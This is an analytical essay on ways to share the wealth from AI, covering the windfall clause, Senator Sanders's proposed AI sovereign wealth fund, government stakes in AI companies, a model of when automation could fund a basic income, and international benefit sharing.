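The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of scientific advancement. Roughly 800 million people, about one in ten, live on less than $3 a day, so they have an urgent claim based on need. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that this claim ends once people's basic needs are met, and that the duty to meet those needs usually falls on governments before companies.

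Bostrom and colleagues add that generosity becomes cheaper as the world gets richer. They argue that when a country is extremely rich, whether it gives anything matters much more than how much it gives. They call this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny quantity.

The table shows what each of the poorest 800 million people would get in a year if the United States gave them a fixed share of its output, which is roughly $30 trillion.

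| Share given | Economy today | 100 times larger | 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.1% | $38 | $3,750 | $37,500 |
| 1% | $375 | $37,500 | $375,000 |

If the economy were 1,000 times larger, giving away 0.1% of it would end poverty, and anything more would be a luxury. But 0.1% of an economy 100 times larger would provide only a modest income, while 1% would provide a comfortable one. The argument therefore holds for extreme wealth, but people will have good reason to argue over percentages for a long time before the economy reaches that level.

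Bostrom and colleagues also imagine spending 5% of world output to give everyone $40,000 a year. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, this would cost about $300 trillion a year, so world output would have to be about $6 quadrillion. That is roughly 50 times 2017 output after adjusting for price differences between countries, or 75 times at market exchange rates.

Reaching that level would take about six doublings of output per person, or about 210 years at the past century's pace of one doubling roughly every 35 years. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that output could double every year, or even every month, once machines can match human minds. The $40,000 income could therefore be two centuries away, or it could come only a few years after such machines arrive. Even then, it wouldn't replace the leverage that workers lose if AI takes their jobs, because whoever paid the income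 could threaten to stop.

### The windfall clause

A windfall clause would turn claims like these into a contract, which a company would sign before anyone knew which developer, if any, would make an extremely large profit. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests a schedule that works like income tax brackets but measures profits as a share of world output.

| Part of the company's profits | Share it gives away |
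|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If a company's profits equal 2% of world output, it owes nothing on the first 0.1% of world output. It owes 1% of the next 0.9%, or 0.009% of world output, and 20% of the remaining 1%, or 0.2% of world output. In total it owes 0.209% of world output, or 10.45% of its profits.

If world output is $120 trillion, this company would earn $2.4 trillion a year and give away about $250 billion, or $31 for every person on Earth. Shared among only the poorest 800 million, it would be about $310 each. No company today earns close to $2.4 trillion a year. A company would start paying when its annual profits reached $120 billion, which is nearly twice Anthropic's annual revenue.

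O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the clause to be cheap to sign. In their example, a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, when it would owe $488 billion a year under the clause. After discounting for the delay and the low odds, they put the expected cost at about $650 million, only 60% more than the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015. They think this low expected cost would also protect directors from lawsuits, because American courts judge a corporate decision by what it seemed to cost at the time. Stock options can likewise turn out to be worth far more than they seemed to be when granted. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when the company was small, and he later made over $5.3 billion from them.

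The clause would cost companies more now, so the best time to get them to sign was when few people took the prospect of such profits seriously. A company that put its chance of such profits at 20% would face an expected cost of about $13 billion on the same assumptions, and its investors would probably object.

Companies could also owe less by splitting up. If the company in the example split into two, each with profits of 1% of world output, together they would owe 0.018% of world output instead of 0.209%. To prevent this, the clause would have to treat related companies as one. A company could also lower its profits by spending more on data centres. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and creative accounting, and admit that the clause probably can't deal with a company that deliberately breaks its promise.

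They also accept that taxes might be better overall, since elected governments would decide how to spend the money. The clause has two advantages over a tax. It needs the agreement of individual companies instead of a political majority, and the money can go to people in any country.

### Sanders's public wealth fund

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the US government to take shares in AI companies now instead of waiting for a windfall. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which would create a public wealth fund through a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, paid in stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury. Existing investors would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Whenever the company issued more shares, including to employees, it would have to give the Treasury an equal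 number.

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts. The bill's definition of an AI business includes large data centres, chips and advanced robots as well as models. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) names Tesla, Nvidia and Dell among the companies the tax would cover, and notes that companies with other businesses would have to split off the AI part.

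Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). Congress could spend 5% of the fund each year, about $350 billion, or roughly $1,060 per American. The payment would be yearly, despite Reason's headline; paying everyone $1,000 a month would cost about $4 trillion a year. The same 5% would also have to cover any spending on health care, education and housing, so larger payments would leave less for those services unless the companies grew.

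The fund has no obvious source of cash for the payments, because the bill bars any payment that would require it to sell shares. Half of Anthropic was worth about $750 billion at the offer price, and 5% of that is $37.5 billion. That is more than half the company's annual revenue, and Anthropic made an operating loss in its latest reported quarter. Older and more profitable companies could pay dividends, but probably not enough to make up for the ones that pay none.

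Seven commissioners would run the fund, vote its shares and put representatives on every company's board. Their goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and their representatives could pursue these even at the expense of profit. Commissioners couldn't own AI stock or have worked for an AI company in the previous two years. The president would choose them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. One party could hold a majority of the seats, but no more than four.

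The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would give the Treasury half of every class of a company's shares, whatever the company's charter said. Read literally, the Act would give the Treasury half of the special shares that let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect directors. The public would then gain a new check on Anthropic partly by weakening the one the trust already provides.

The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. The official record shows only the version Sanders introduced, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both houses pass it first. Sanders could reintroduce it once Democrats control both houses. The Senate can pass some tax bills with a simple majority, but Trump could still veto this one.

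### What the companies and Trump have suggested

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", AP reported. Sanders's bill quotes this proposal and one from Anthropic for a fund that would "shape the sector's behavior" and share AI wealth more equally, but neither quotation supports a 50% tax.

In July, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) covered reports of a much smaller offer. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5% of the company would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $190 per American. If the government paid out 5% of that each year, as Sanders's fund would, each American would get about $9 a year. A source told Reuters that month that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government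 Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Trump has said that public stakes in AI companies could become "a partnership with the American public". When TIME later asked him about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might" and pointed to the government's deal with the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government invested $8.9 billion in Intel for 9.9% of its shares, without a board seat.

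That deal has done well so far. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the stake's value reached $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion. The government has spent around $30 billion on 43 such deals, and analysts say the legal authority for many of them is untested. The administration made these deals without asking Congress, and no law provides for paying the gains to citizens.

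| Arrangement | Who pays | Who controls it | Who receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Shareholders, if profits become extremely large | Whoever the clause names to distribute the money | People anywhere |
| Sanders's fund | Existing shareholders, at once | Seven commissioners, with votes and board seats | People in the United States |
| Reported OpenAI stake | OpenAI's other shareholders, if it gives the shares away | No terms announced | The US government, and perhaps citizens |
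| Intel-style stake | Taxpayers, who buy the shares | The administration, without a board seat | The Treasury |

### Would a 50% tax be expropriation?

Reason objects that Sanders's bill would seize property by forcing companies to create stock and hand it over, regardless of what their shareholders wanted. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "the most hideous form of crony capitalism". Billionaires would lose the most, but employees and pension funds also own AI stock. The tax would also halve the OpenAI Foundation's percentage stake in OpenAI and leave Anthropic's founders with less to give to charity.

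A tax can have a high rate without being expropriation or stopping investment. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, and they still drill there. But *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) argues that AI companies are very different from the industries behind the wealth funds of Norway and Alaska. Norway owned its oil before anyone drilled for it, and an oil field can't move abroad. Norway also lets companies deduct their costs, whereas Sanders would take half of a company even if it had never made a profit.

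Investors who have already paid for data centres can't undo that decision, so a tax imposed only once might do little damage. But this tax would also apply to every company that later reached $200 million in AI sales. Suppose a start-up would cost $600 million to build and has a 10% chance of being worth $10 billion. If its investors keep everything, they can expect $1 billion on average, so it is worth building. If they keep half, they can expect only $500 million, which is less than the cost.

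The $200 million threshold makes this worse. The owners of a company with AI sales of $199 million would keep the whole company, but with another $2 million in sales they would lose half of it. They would be better off not growing unless they expected the company to more than double in value. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the brackets in their windfall clause so that a company always gains from earning more. A steep tax on very large AI profits would do less harm than the tax on shares, although it wouldn't give the public any votes.

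Senator Sanders's bill would give the Treasury shares in AI companies for nothing, so the Treasury couldn't lose money if AI stocks crashed. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, says that the companies would bear the losses and the public couldn't lose money. But families might come to rely on the fund's payments, and a crash would cut them. Alaska's yearly dividend, which the bill cites as a model, fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

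### When the government is owner, customer and regulator

A government that owns shares in an AI company also buys its products and regulates it. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who compares such a government to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams."

A government stake in an AI company could create a conflict of interest. In 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to OpenAI. If the government had owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would have profited from driving customers from Anthropic to OpenAI. Even if officials had acted for honest reasons, Anthropic could not have been sure of that.

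Public ownership could also make a developer more careful. In the earlier example of a $5 billion delay and a $100 billion accident, a company that paid for a fifth of the damage would gain from the delay only if it cut the risk of an accident by more than 25 percentage points. If citizens owned half the company and were also the people an accident would hurt, the delay would cost them $2.5 billion. An accident would cost them $90 billion, because private shareholders would pay only $10 billion of the damage. Citizens would therefore gain from the delay if it cut the risk by more than about 2.8 percentage points.

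This supports the argument in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends". But the people in charge may not weigh losses as citizens would. If blocking a model cut OpenAI's value by 15%, Sanders's fund would lose about $94 billion. A president might worry more about smaller payments before an election than about an accident that might never happen. Sanders's commissioners would have some protection, because the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, but officials managing an Intel-style stake would have much less.

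American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that Sanders's commission could lead companies to stop competing. American law bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors, but the commission would have representatives on every company's board. Those representatives would share the same goals and might vote the same way.

Less competition usually means higher prices, so this is a reasonable fear. But less competition could also make an AI race safer. An owner with half of both OpenAI and Anthropic would have little reason to care which of them wins, and a strong reason to stop either from cutting precautions to get ahead. However, the bill forbids the commission from coordinating how competitors compete, which might rule out a joint slowdown. Sanders's bill would be better if it explicitly allowed coordination on safety and kept the ban for everything else.

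### Offers made before there is a profit

A company that doesn't yet make much profit gives up little by promising to share its profits. OpenAI has already removed its caps on investors' returns. Giving the government shares in the company would be a firmer commitment, since the government could sell them or refuse to give them back.

But a company that gives shares to a government can also get favors in return. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to become profitable. If OpenAI gave away 5% of its stock, its other shareholders would gain as long as the gift raised the company's value by more than 5.3%, which one weakened safety rule or one large contract might be enough to do.

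Governments could still accept such offers, but ask for non-voting shares, have an independent fund hold them, and insist on the same percentage from every large developer. With equal stakes, officials would have no financial reason to favour one company over another, although they would still profit from going easy on all of them.

### When could AI pay for a basic income?

Sanders's payments would be far too small to live on. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2026) asks how productive AI would have to become before the United States could use income from automation to give every adult $12,000 a year. Those payments would cost about 11% of GDP.

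In Nayebi's model, machines can do 42% of the tasks in the economy, and that share stays fixed. AI makes the machines better at those tasks but creates no new jobs. Operating and compliance costs use up 60% of the income from automation, and the government takes a share of the rest through taxes or ownership. The tasks complement one another, so the human work around automation limits how valuable it can be.

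The calculation has two steps. The income that automation must earn, as a share of GDP, is the cost of the payments divided by the share that reaches the government:

Income needed = 0.11 ÷ (public share × 0.4)

Nayebi's figures put this income at about 14% of GDP today. The productivity threshold, as a multiple of today's level, is then:

Threshold = (income needed ÷ 0.14)^0.66

The table lists Nayebi's thresholds for several public shares and the income each one requires. The national figures are tax rates, which are only a rough guide to what a government would collect.

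| Public share | Productivity threshold | Income needed from automation |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (United Arab Emirates) | 7.7 times today's | 306% of GDP |
| 14.5% (United States) | 5.6 | 190% |
| 22% (Norway) | 4.2 | 125% |
| 29.7% (Japan) | 3.5 | 93% |
| 33% | 3.2 | 83% |

Nayebi concludes that raising the public share from 14.5% to 33% would help as much as a large improvement in AI, and that raising it further would help less. He presents the threshold of 5.6 as demanding but not "science-fictional".

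The last column shows that, at the present American tax rate, automation would have to earn nearly twice the country's GDP, which is impossible because no part of an economy can earn more than the whole. The same is true of any public share below 27.5%. The model therefore implies that the United States could not fund this basic income at today's tax rate, however good AI became, unless the costs of running AI fell from 60% to below about 24%. The model also has the odd feature that total output falls as AI improves if the amounts of capital and labour stay the same, so its exact thresholds deserve little weight.

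Nayebi's main conclusion still holds and even looks stronger, because better AI cannot make up for a government that collects too little. A smaller payment of about $5,450 a year to each adult would be more realistic and would cost 5% of GDP. With a public share of 33%, automation would have to earn 38% of GDP, and Nayebi's threshold would fall to 1.9.

In the model, sharing the gains through taxes also conflicts with sharing them through competition. A few dominant companies would earn bigger profits for the government to tax, while competition would shrink those profits and lower prices. People who buy a lot of AI services would gain more from competition, and people who buy almost nothing would gain more from a tax.

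### People outside the United States

Sanders's bill declares that AI draws on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and that its wealth "must benefit humanity", but it would pay only people in the United States, about 4% of the world's population. If an American teacher has a claim because her writing helped train a model, so does a Kenyan teacher whose writing was used. Nayebi similarly argues that being able to collect tax revenue doesn't give a country the sole right to it.

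Sanders could reply that Congress answers to Americans and would never pass a fund that paid foreigners. That is probably true, and it makes a national fund easier to create, but it doesn't show that other people's claims matter less.

Other governments can try to collect their own share. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in November that he agreed in principle with Sanders's idea and had asked two ministries to study a Malaysian fund, according to Lowyat.NET's *Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* (2026). His government hasn't decided how to finance the fund or who would receive the money. Malaysia already attaches conditions to foreign investment. Google is investing $15 billion there and has promised 600 million ringgit (about 1% of that sum) for water supply, as well as AI training for 1,000 people.

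Malaysia can bargain for a share of the benefits because companies want to build data centres there. A country that only buys AI services has to tax the sales instead, and the United States may retaliate. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Governments with savings can buy shares in American AI companies, as Norway's oil fund can, but the countries most in need have the least money to invest.

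The remaining possibility is for the countries and companies that gain most from AI to share the benefits voluntarily. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) groups the options into sharing the resources needed to build AI, such as computing power and data, widening access to finished AI systems, and transferring some of the money AI earns.

Computing power gives a country the most independence, because the country could train or adapt models for its own languages and keep using them if relations with the supplier broke down. But it would also need cheap electricity and skilled engineers, and the supplier couldn't easily stop it from misusing the chips or passing them on.

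Access to finished models is cheaper and quicker to provide. A clinic could use an AI system for diagnosis even if no one in the country knew how to train one. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that technology can sometimes help poor people more reliably than aid, and they cite the spread of telephones in low-income countries. However, two billion people have no internet access, and foreign users can lose a model suddenly, as happened when an American order shut down Fable in June.

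Money is the most flexible option, because people can spend it on food or a roof if they need those more than access to a chatbot. It is also the easiest for a donor to cut and for a corrupt government to steal. Direct payments to people's phones would reduce the theft, but they would miss many of the poorest people.

The Covid-19 pandemic gives some idea of how voluntary sharing works under pressure. In 2020, governments and charities set up a programme called COVAX to share vaccines fairly, aiming to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. Rich countries had promised to share, but they put their own citizens first as soon as supplies were short and bought most of the early doses. COVAX delivered less than half its target by the deadline. Its doses still saved many lives, which supports the point that giving something is much better than giving nothing.

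An international fund could avoid some of this by taking its shares in AI companies before the largest profits arrive. At recent valuations, a 5% stake in both OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth about $138 billion in total. Paying out 5% of that each year would give the poorest 800 million people less than $9 each per year. The payments would grow with the companies, but the fund would still depend on American courts to protect its shares and on the US government to let the money leave the country.
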